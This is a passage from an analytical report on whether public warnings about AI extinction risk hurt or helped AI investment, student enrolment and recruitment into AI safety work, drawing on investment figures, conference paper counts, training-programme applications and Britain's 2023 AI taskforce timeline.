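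The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that labelled Musk and Hawking "alarmists", argued early on that warnings would harm AI research. In January 2016 ITIF (2016) gave its annual Luddite Award to the scientists and celebrities who had raised the alarm. They won 27% of a public vote, against nine other nominees that included campaigners against genetically modified food. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which "is likely to erode support" for research. He offered no figures, and he acknowledged the irony that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a rebuttal in ACM Ubiquity, objected that not all innovation is good, which disputes ITIF's values but not its claim that warnings erode support for research.

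Some researchers feared that warnings about AI could cause another collapse in funding, like those of the 1970s and the late 1980s. Yann LeCun used to warn that hype had repeatedly killed the field. In September 2016 a panel of researchers convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence wrote that public fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, and hold back work on safety too. But the earlier collapses, known as "AI winters", happened because funders stopped believing that AI would work. Someone who thinks AI could end the world expects it to work extremely well, so the AI winters give less support than they seem to for the argument that warnings damage the field.

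Jensen Huang is now the best-known person making the argument. In July 2026 he conceded that the warnings had served their purpose, but complained that AI leaders were frightening Americans about unemployment and Washington about China (The News International, 2026, *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public*). Fear of a Chinese lead seems more likely to raise American spending on AI than to cut it. By September he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and alleged "ulterior reasons" for the warnings (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also wants governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). Huang has an interest here, because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers. He blames the warnings for scaring investors, but after a decade of them Nvidia became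 the first public company worth $4 trillion, in July 2025.

### Investment and papers

The table gives two measures of activity around the first two waves of warning. The first is investment, using Stanford HAI's figures, which include acquisitions and share offerings. The second is the number of papers researchers submitted to NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. The submission counts come from Paper Copilot's *NIPS Statistics*, except the 2025 count, which comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

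| Year | Corporate AI investment | Change | NeurIPS submissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $19.0bn | +31% | 1,678 | +18% |
| 2015 | $25.4bn | +34% | 1,838 | +10% |
| 2016 | $33.8bn | +33% | 2,425 | +32% |
| 2017 | $53.7bn | +59% | 3,240 | +34% |
| 2022 | $253.3bn | −30% | 10,411 | +14% |
| 2023 | $201.0bn | −21% | 12,345 | +19% |
| 2024 | $253.0bn | +26% | 15,671 | +27% |
| 2025 | $581.7bn | +130% | 21,575 | +38% |

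After 2015, growth in investment held steady for a year and then sped up. It should have slowed if the first wave of warnings had frightened investors. Growth in submissions to NeurIPS sped up immediately.

AI investment fell by 21% in 2023, the year of the second wave's pause letter and extinction statement. This is weak evidence for the critics, because the fall had started the year before, when interest rates rose and technology shares slumped. Meanwhile, funding for generative AI, the technology that had alarmed the signatories, rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes this figure from an earlier AI Index. The letters may still have deterred some investment, but any such effect was much weaker than the attraction of ChatGPT, which was drawing money in at the same time.

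Private investment in AI, excluding acquisitions and share offerings, reached $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. Large technology companies are also spending their own money. In 2025 Google announced a $40 billion investment in Texas data centres and AI infrastructure through 2027, according to Stanford HAI. That year OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX launched Stargate, a venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. Not all of this spending is for AI research, since many of the new data centres will serve paying customers. But researchers need the same chips, and companies would not be buying millions of them if fear of AI risk were holding them back.

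Private AI investment in the United States, where many of the loudest warnings come from, grew by 160% in 2025, compared with 32% in China and 7% in Europe. If warnings strongly deterred investors, the United States probably wouldn't have ranked first. This is a weak test, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the Chinese figure leaves out state investment funds.

The number of papers has kept growing too. NeurIPS accepted 403 papers in 2015, according to IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Brief Review NIPS 2015*, and 5,290 in its main track in 2025. Acceptances across all tracks rose from 6,233 in 2025 to 9,112 in 2026, according to ELLIS's *NeurIPS 2026*. Submissions are a better measure of how many people are doing research, since organisers decide how many papers to accept, but they may exaggerate recent growth because AI tools have made papers quicker to write. Stanford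 HAI's broader count of AI publications grew more slowly, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024.

### Public research budgets

Frightened legislators could harm public research more than private investment, because they control the public budget. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI, about a fourteenth of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone. That twelve-year total doesn't show whether spending dipped after either wave of warnings, but European figures are more informative. Britain made 28% of its AI contract commitments for the whole period in 2024, and Germany made 40%. If spending had been even, each year would have accounted for about 8%. So both governments, which had heard the 2023 warnings, were spending more on AI the year after.

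In 2025, the US federal government cancelled billions of dollars of research funding for American universities. The cancellations affected many fields and arose from the administration's disputes with universities, so they are not evidence of alarm about AI.

### Why growth does not settle it

None of these figures rules out that growth would have been faster without the warnings. Corporate investment in AI grew by an average of 36.8% a year between 2015 and 2025. If the warnings had cut that rate by one percentage point, growth without them would have been 37.8% a year, and investment in 2025 would have been about $626 billion, some $44 billion more than the actual figure. Even a loss that large would not be visible in the data, because yearly changes ranged from −30% to +130%.

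The data rule out the collapse in funding that some researchers feared in 2016. They also count against any effect large enough to visibly slow yearly growth after 2015. A smaller negative effect remains possible, but the burden of proof is on those who believe in it, and so far they have mostly cited conversations with worried teenagers.

### Students

The critics' best figures are for enrolment. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that the number of undergraduates studying computing at US four-year institutions fell by 8.4% in spring 2026, while undergraduate numbers overall rose by 1.3%. The drop the previous autumn was the largest in one year for any major since at least 2020, according to Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. That drop ended a boom in which computer science degrees rose about fivefold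 between 2008 and 2024. Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which follows a fixed group of North American departments, found that new enrolment fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates.

The drop in bachelor's enrolment ended "years of uninterrupted growth" in the association's data and came two years after Andrew Ng's complaint about frightened school students. Warnings could take that long to affect enrolment, since somebody who was 16 when the extinction statement appeared would have started university in 2025. But the numbers of new master's and doctoral students, who were already adults in 2023, also fell in 2025, which suggests a cause that affected everybody that year.

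There are several possible causes. Michigan Public (2026) cited disruption to student visas, cancelled research funding and students' worries about AI's effect on jobs. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, so students have a practical reason to avoid programming even if they don't expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Forecasts of job losses, such as Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, may have added to their worries.

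Doctoral applications are even harder to reconcile with the argument that warnings damaged AI research. Between 2022 and 2025, applications from abroad to the departments in the survey rose from 15,469 to 29,071, and applications from within the United States rose from 4,444 to 6,419, according to the Computing Research Association. The number of new doctoral students still fell in 2025, because universities were short of places or foreign students could not take them up. Some of the rise in applications may come from nervous candidates each applying to more universities, rather than from more people applying. Even so, a 44% rise in American applications during the years of greatest publicity is not what one would expect if warnings were driving students from research.

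Some students have also moved into fields closer to AI. Nearly 80,000 undergraduates and graduate students were studying data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, and the National Student Clearinghouse reports growth at both levels. Fear of extinction may well have changed some students' plans, but it probably explains little of the fall in computer science enrolment.

### Restricted models, delays and departures

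Evidence of a narrower harm, less sharing of research, is easier to find. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it for deception and spam. It released the model in stages over the next nine months. The stated danger was misuse rather than extinction, but fear of more powerful systems also influenced how much OpenAI planned to publish. In January 2016 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had written to Musk that as the company got closer to building AI it would make sense "to start being less open". He was discussing an article about how sharing the research could help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe superintelligence. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. The email is close to conclusive evidence, since it dates from years before the policy changed and gives a catastrophic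 risk as the reason.

Commercial rivalry also encouraged secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details, and Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason. By 2025 the developers of 80 of 95 notable AI models had kept their training code private, according to Stanford HAI, whereas in 2020 about as many published it as withheld it. The survey does not explain the change. Without the code, outside researchers cannot reproduce results or check safety claims, but companies would have kept much of their valuable code private even without warnings about AI risk.

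Warnings also seem to have delayed at least one product. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before releasing it to the public in March 2023. Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that this concern mattered less after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The delay probably held back public use of chatbots by a few months at most, because ChatGPT came out in the meantime.

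Compliance costs are harder to attribute. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system. But the proposal mostly concerned uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so most of those costs came from worries about present harms.

A few well-known researchers have left their jobs over the risks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. He was 75 and already close to retirement. Others stayed in the field, such as Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, a company that raised $1 billion within months. Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used system for recognising objects in images, did abandon his line of work, citing military uses and privacy.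 Those are present harms, so his departure doesn't show whether talk of extinction drives researchers away.

### The comparison with nuclear power

American nuclear power shrank amid public alarm. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and for decades afterwards utilities started almost no new reactors and cancelled many they had already ordered. Someone who remembers this might understandably worry about frightening the public over AI.

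However, the decline in reactor orders began before the Three Mile Island accident, though the accident made recovery much harder. Utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978, the year before it happened. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing had become expensive, and builders were exceeding their budgets. Alarm contributed to some of those costs, because opponents fought licences in court and regulators demanded changes to half-built plants, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the economic problems.

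The mechanism doesn't apply well to AI either. A US utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor, and if a plant takes ten years to build, opponents have ten years to delay it while interest accumulates. Until recently AI developers needed no comparable permission and could release a new model within months. Demand for AI is also rising, whereas demand for new power stations was falling. Data centres are probably the closest parallel, because they have neighbours and need planning permission. Residents who oppose them tend to complain about electricity bills, water and noise.

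### How warnings helped to found OpenAI

The opposite claim is that warnings brought money into AI. The best evidence for it is the founding of two companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he wrote in an email to Musk, later an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If someone was going to build it, he argued, it would be better for someone other than Google to do so first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

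They launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted its stated aim of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". ITIF, which accused Musk of frightening investors, published its Luddite shortlist the same month. OpenAI, which he had just helped to start, would later attract more investors than almost any other laboratory.

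This is strong evidence by the standards of process tracing, because Altman was writing in private, before the decision, and gave the danger as his reason. He also had other motives. He ran a company that looked for promising start-ups, and both men disliked the idea of Google controlling the technology. In 2023 Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI since the early 2000s, was "critical in the decision to start openai". He seemed to be teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted nobody to build such systems, but the emails make the claim believable.

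Fear of AI directly brought in only modest sums. OpenAI announced $1 billion of commitments, a figure Musk had urged because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Much larger sums arrived from 2019 onwards, but the first big investor, Microsoft, was worried about competition from Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training AI models. The email came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the month after Scott sent it.

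### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had shared two beliefs: models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and making them bigger would not be enough to make them safe. The first belief came from AI progress, particularly the group's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The second had a longer history, since Amodei had been advising on safety grants in 2015. The evidence about motives is weaker than it is for OpenAI, because it consists mainly of public statements the founders made after they had a company to promote.

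The list of investors is stronger evidence. Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. All three were also major donors to AI safety, and an ordinary venture capitalist probably wouldn't have backed a company with no product on the same terms. In these cases, concern about catastrophe brought in capital to develop frontier models. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to non-profits.

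$704 million over two years is tiny compared with global corporate investment in AI, which was $360.7 billion in 2021 alone. Later investors in Anthropic, which raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, were probably drawn more by its prospects than by its caution.

### Danger as advertising

A more cynical account is that talk of danger attracts money because it makes AI sound powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and inflates an industry's own boasts. In March 2023 the journalist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies wanted people to fear their products, because a program that might end the world would also seem able to write a marketing plan. The 2023 Nature editorial made a similar argument about nations and companies. Huang also suspects "ulterior reasons" for the warnings, although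 he thinks they repel investors.

The argument is plausible for publicity. Few people outside the field would have heard of GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it. There is much less evidence that investors responded to the danger. If danger were the selling point, one would expect to find it in the documents that persuaded people to invest. But Anthropic's 2023 pitch was about power and profit. According to TechCrunch, the company told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Scott's email about OpenAI likewise focused on Google's lead.

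Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reject the claim that warnings increased investment. They find no evidence for it and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in generative AI, and the rush to build it then worried others. They also point out that some warnings, such as those about AI helping to make biological weapons, don't depend on an all-powerful machine and so make poor advertising.

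This reply is mostly convincing for the boom since late 2022, but it takes ChatGPT's existence as given. If Altman's emails mean what they appear to mean, earlier warnings helped create OpenAI, which built ChatGPT and so set off both the investment and the later warnings. Warnings would then be a cause of AI progress as well as a result of it.

How much difference this made depends on how soon somebody else would have released a comparable chatbot. Google had announced one, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from the public, so the delay might have been short, and a year is a reasonable guess. If the boom had started a year later and otherwise followed the same course, investment in 2025 would have been about $253 billion instead of $582 billion. That gap is more than seven times what would have been lost if warnings had cut growth by one percentage point a year.

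## Recruitment into AI safety work

The number of people working on AI safety grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Both figures come from the same author. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave the first, and *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* compares the two. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, while non-technical work covers policy, governance and campaigning.

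| Full-time equivalents | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The total grew by a factor of 2.75 in three years, and the cube root of 2.75 is about 1.40, which gives the 40%.

### How reliable the count is

The author searched for safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then used each one's website and published work to guess how many of its staff worked on safety. The 2025 list has about 115 organisations. Readers who worked at some of them corrected some guesses upward and others downward. A reader at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped launch put its technical staff at 18, while the list had 10. Another, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought only about a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did relevant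 work. The first version of the list also counted one organisation twice.

The bigger problem is that the list leaves out most people who do safety research at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, such as ordinary computer science departments. It also omits many Chinese groups. Records from MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainee safety researchers with experienced mentors, also suggest that the list's total is too low. MATS has 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That is roughly 300 to 400 people, depending on how many of the 631 finished in 2026. If the list were complete, MATS alone would have trained about 30% of the field. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the field is larger than the list.

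The same author fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025, and these give much lower growth than 40%, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Part of the gap comes from how the author estimated past staff numbers. In the 2022 version, the author assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 version gives each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind, with 30 safety researchers in 2025, has 30 in 2010 as well. This overstates early staff numbers and understates growth. When a reader who remembered 2015 objected that at most 30 people were doing such research then, the author agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high.

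The 40% figure has the opposite fault, because the author counted more strictly in 2022. Readers that year persuaded the author to lower several numbers. One said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. Another could find only five relevant names at the Leverhulme Centre, two of them doubtful. The 2025 list counts 20 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre.

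A fairer comparison uses the 2025 list for both years. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022 had about 400 technical and 300 non-technical staff in 2025. Using 700 instead of 400 as the 2022 total lowers growth to 16% a year. That is too low, because it counts people those organisations hired after 2022 as 2022 staff. The true rate must be between 16% and 40%, and a rate in the twenties seems most likely. There does not appear to be a recount for 2026.

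Some of the people on the list also issue the warnings. PauseAI and ControlAI, two campaign groups that started in 2023, have about 30 staff between them. Using the headcount to measure the effect of warnings therefore counts a little of the cause as part of the effect.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Data on research papers extend into 2026. That year a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety.

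| Conference year | Labelled as safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Two changes multiply together to produce this:

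growth in safety papers = growth of the conferences × growth in safety's share

111 ≈ 4.4 × 25

If safety had kept its 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers instead of 999, so the growth of the conferences explains little of the rise. But the 25-fold increase in share is measured from 2019, when there were only nine safety papers, and a few classifier errors in that year would change the result a lot. Measured from 2020, the share rose 12-fold.

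The results also depend on how safety is defined. The language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety (the risks of advanced or misaligned systems); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Papers on biased hiring software or chatbots that invent facts should not count as safety. The largest safety topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It is hard to separate from research on explaining a model's decisions, which is very similar but belongs to a different class.

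Only 101 papers in the safety class, or 4%, deal directly with catastrophe: they are about testing for dangerous capabilities, AI systems that scheme or deceive, controlling untrusted systems, or biological risks. More than half of the class concerns training models to behave as intended, making them robust against hostile inputs, finding ways to break them, or building safeguards. A company that sells a chatbot needs all of this work, even if it has never considered extinction.

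The classifier also can't distinguish new work from new wording. A researcher who had studied hostile inputs for years might have started calling the subject "safety" in abstracts after 2023 because the word had become fashionable, which would raise the count with no change in the research. Warnings could have caused that shift too, but they would have affected vocabulary rather than recruitment.

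The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. Researchers submitted most of the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024. This timing is consistent with people changing subject after the spring 2023 warnings, but also with people experimenting on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had recently become available. Before then, few academics had access to a model that could refuse a request or be tricked into complying. The mix of topics favours the second explanation, since so many of the papers are about attacking and training chatbots.

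Most of these researchers don't work for the organisations in the headcount. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the conclusion. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently thanked donor, is acknowledged in 120 papers across all the years, or about 5%. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew 15-fold while the headcount less than tripled. If the papers are a fair guide, most of the newcomers were university researchers who added safety to their existing work, as the headcount's author had suspected.

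### How people came to the subject

The surveys on how people first encountered AI safety are small, and most of them ask about something slightly different. In one informal inquiry, three people with machine learning backgrounds, all taking an online safety course, named various introductions to the subject, but all said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. Another person the inquirer had approached replied that they hadn't mentioned the book at all. Three people who had already signed up for a course can't represent the field, though their answers fit the earlier evidence that the book reached donors.

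In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, 50.7% said that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism. The movement includes many people who work on poverty or animal welfare rather than AI, but the survey suggests that advice within a community was recruiting people well before the open letters of 2023.

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, has better evidence of this. Of the people who took its 2022 alignment course, 18 already worked on safety more or less full-time when it began, and 123 did by 2024. BlueDot credits the course with only 20 of the 105 newcomers and estimates that the other 85 would have entered the field anyway, but later. These people had enrolled before the pause letter, and most of them before ChatGPT, so the warnings of spring 2023 cannot have introduced them to the subject.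 An analyst who compared staff numbers in early 2023 and 2024 would still count many of them in the increase after the letters.

Entrants' accounts of what they would otherwise have done are more useful than their memories of a first encounter. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) asked the fellowship's trainees what they might have done instead, allowing several answers. Half said they might have done independent research, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company. One would have been "supporting ML capabilities research in a non-lead role". So safety work draws some people away from building more powerful AI, which slightly supports the claim that warnings damage AI research, though the cohort had only 60 people.

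### Applications to training programmes

Applications respond faster than staff numbers to public talk of AI risk, because anybody alarmed by a newspaper article can apply the same week. MATS has the longest series of application figures. The first two figures come from the programme's retrospectives, which may have counted slightly differently. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications from summer 2024 onwards.

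| Cohort | Applicants | Change from same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | +157% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | +105% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Applications for summer 2023 were open from 8 April to 7 May, according to SERI MATS (2023), as the programme was then called. They opened soon after the pause letter and closed before the extinction statement. The deadline for the following winter was 10 November, months after both, yet 32 fewer people applied than for the summer.

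The 7% fall is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks, because the two seasons differ. In the next two years, winter cohorts attracted 26% and 11% fewer applicants than the summer cohorts before them, so a 7% fall is, if anything, rather good for a winter. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS had also cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30, and that they had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off. MATS had advertised the summer round more widely than usual, with a Twitter post and mentions on a popular YouTube and TikTok channel, although it had yet to see "a massive influx of applicants" from these while applications were open.

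No directly comparable figure exists for the number of applicants before the warnings. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and about 15% a year later. Stiffer competition for places would be expected in a new programme's second year, and ChatGPT was also released between the two rounds.

The largest rise in MATS applications came in summer 2024, when they more than doubled. If the warnings caused this, they took about a year to do so. People might need that long to learn some machine learning and decide to leave a job, and an interrupted time series covering only the first few months would miss them. But over a year, many other things could also have raised applications, including better models, a better-known programme and friends who had already been through it. The letters probably contributed to the 2024 rise, but the MATS figures don't show how much.

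Other programmes now also receive many applications. Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop applications*, reports more than 700 applications for the first cohort of a three-day workshop for experienced professionals. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* says the charity now screens applicants for its advice sessions automatically because so many apply each month. Its application numbers would be a poor measure of alarm about AI, however, because 80,000 Hours has changed whom it wants to advise. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of the advising team says that applicants not primarily interested in AI will be held to a higher standard. Some people who would once have written about poverty on the form will therefore write about AI or not apply.

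At one point BlueDot Impact had taught more than 2,000 people since 2022, and by 2026 it had over 6,000 alumni, according to Longterm Wiki. These figures count people who finished a course, so they reflect how many places were available as much as how many people wanted one. BlueDot has automated most of its administration, and the logistics of a course now take about a fifth of one person's time, which alone would let it teach far more people.

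Applications to the winter MATS cohort cannot show the effect of the September 2026 warnings, because the deadline was 6 September (MATS, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the surge of public attention to 9 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Many other programmes had also closed their winter rounds by October, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). The first MATS figures that could show an effect will be those for summer 2027.

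### More applicants than places

Even if the warnings did produce applicants, most of them didn't get in. MATS had 461 applicants and 60 trainees on its main research programme in summer 2023. Three years later it had 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates and made 126 offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicant numbers rose almost fivefold while places only doubled, so more applicants would have meant more rejections.

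The number of training places depended on funding and mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, soon after the well-known public warnings of 2023, Rocket and colleagues could not admit as many people as their mentors wanted because the programme was short of funds. Trainees named funding as an obstacle to a safety career more often at the end of the programme than at the start. The field had willing recruits but too few paid posts, so more grants could increase the number of people working in it even if nobody else became worried about AI risk.

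That is a good argument that paid posts were the immediate cause of growth, but the warnings may still have influenced the donors who funded those posts, as the 2015 letter influenced Open Philanthropy. Pay also doesn't seem to be what attracts people. When MATS asked earlier alumni the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. People who had already taken part are a biased group to ask, but many of them had the skills to earn several times as much elsewhere.

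Training also creates jobs. Former trainees founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Timaeus, which studies how they learn. Together, the two had about 27 staff on the 2025 list. In a survey by MATS, one respondent wrote that Apollo would not exist without the programme, and another guessed that it had brought Timaeus forward by more than a year. MATS cautions that its later alumni survey leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Still, the field can grow this way after the publicity has faded, as an early donor pays for a fellowship and a few fellows start organisations that hire others.

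### Commercial demand and the wider AI field

Companies have their own reasons for hiring safety staff. Vacancies related to AI safety rose by 91% in twelve months, according to LinkedIn figures in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report from 1 October. Almost all of those twelve months came before Coxon's resignation. The category is broad and covers people who check that products comply with regulations. Examples include an analyst at Anthropic who enforces child protection rules, for up to $285,000 a year, and a child and family safety strategist at Google. Those jobs deal with present harms, so we can infer little about fear of extinction from an increase in them, though it suggests that companies still care about everyday harm.

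Vacancies for some other AI jobs grew faster, rising by 169% for forensic analysts of AI systems and by 226% for specialists who install AI at a customer's business. These may well be small categories that LinkedIn picked because they were growing quickly, in which case they make safety look slower than a fair sample of AI jobs would. LinkedIn reported in August 2026 that US postings for all AI jobs had roughly doubled since 2023. Safety vacancies seem to have roughly doubled in one year, compared with about three for US AI vacancies overall, but the two figures cover different places and periods, and nobody has published the number of safety vacancies behind the percentage.

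AI hiring has also grown while other hiring has not. *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data* (Shapero, 2026) reports that global hiring is 20% below its pre-pandemic level. A young engineer looking for work in 2025 had good reasons to move towards any kind of AI work, and safety work was one way to enter the field.

AI safety remains a tiny field compared with the rest of the AI industry. LinkedIn carried 639,000 AI-related job postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, nearly three times the number of people in the whole safety field, although some of those employees work on safety.

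The three conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, which gives a rough measure of how fast AI research grew. If safety staff had grown at the same rate, the 400 of 2022 would have become 980, so general growth in AI could account for 580 of the 700 extra people. This comparison is crude, since safety would not necessarily have kept up with the rest of AI, and the warnings may be part of the reason that it did. But the 2022 count was probably too low, so safety staff may have grown more slowly than AI research.

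Three public bodies founded in 2023 or 2024 employ about as many safety staff as the remaining 120 people. The 2025 list includes 75 at the British AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at their American counterpart. Without those 135 posts, the headcount would have grown by a factor of 2.4, almost exactly as much as the conferences. If the warnings of 2023 made safety work grow faster than AI in general, they may have done so mainly by persuading governments to hire.

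## Britain's 2023 taskforce, summit and safety institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has the most safety staff of the three public bodies in that headcount. It began in March 2023 as a taskforce to build up British AI. Campaigners then published the two best-known public warnings about AI, and by November ministers had turned the taskforce into an institute that tests companies' models for dangers.

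The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. They also wanted specialised regulators, certification of AI systems and public money for technical safety research. Elon Musk signed, as did the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2023). No leading company paused and no government forced one to, so any effect on policy must have come through the smaller requests.

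On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and the president of the European Commission quoted it that September. Because the statement included no particular policy, people who disagreed about remedies could sign it together. This also makes its influence hard to trace, since a government could present almost any measure on AI as a response to it.

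### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government, drafts a memo on language models |
| 13 March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
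| 24 May | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| 1–2 November | Sunak hosts the summit at Bletchley Park and launches the AI Safety Institute |

Neither warning can have prompted the taskforce. The UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), a paper on defence and foreign policy, announced it nine days before the pause letter and one day before GPT-4's release. ChatGPT is a possible cause, since OpenAI had released it the previous November.

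The government announced the £100 million a month after the pause letter, which could therefore have influenced the sum, and five weeks before the extinction statement. The IBTimes UK article *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* discussed the letter and the money together, so a reader could easily have taken the funding for a response to the letter.

### What the £100 million was for

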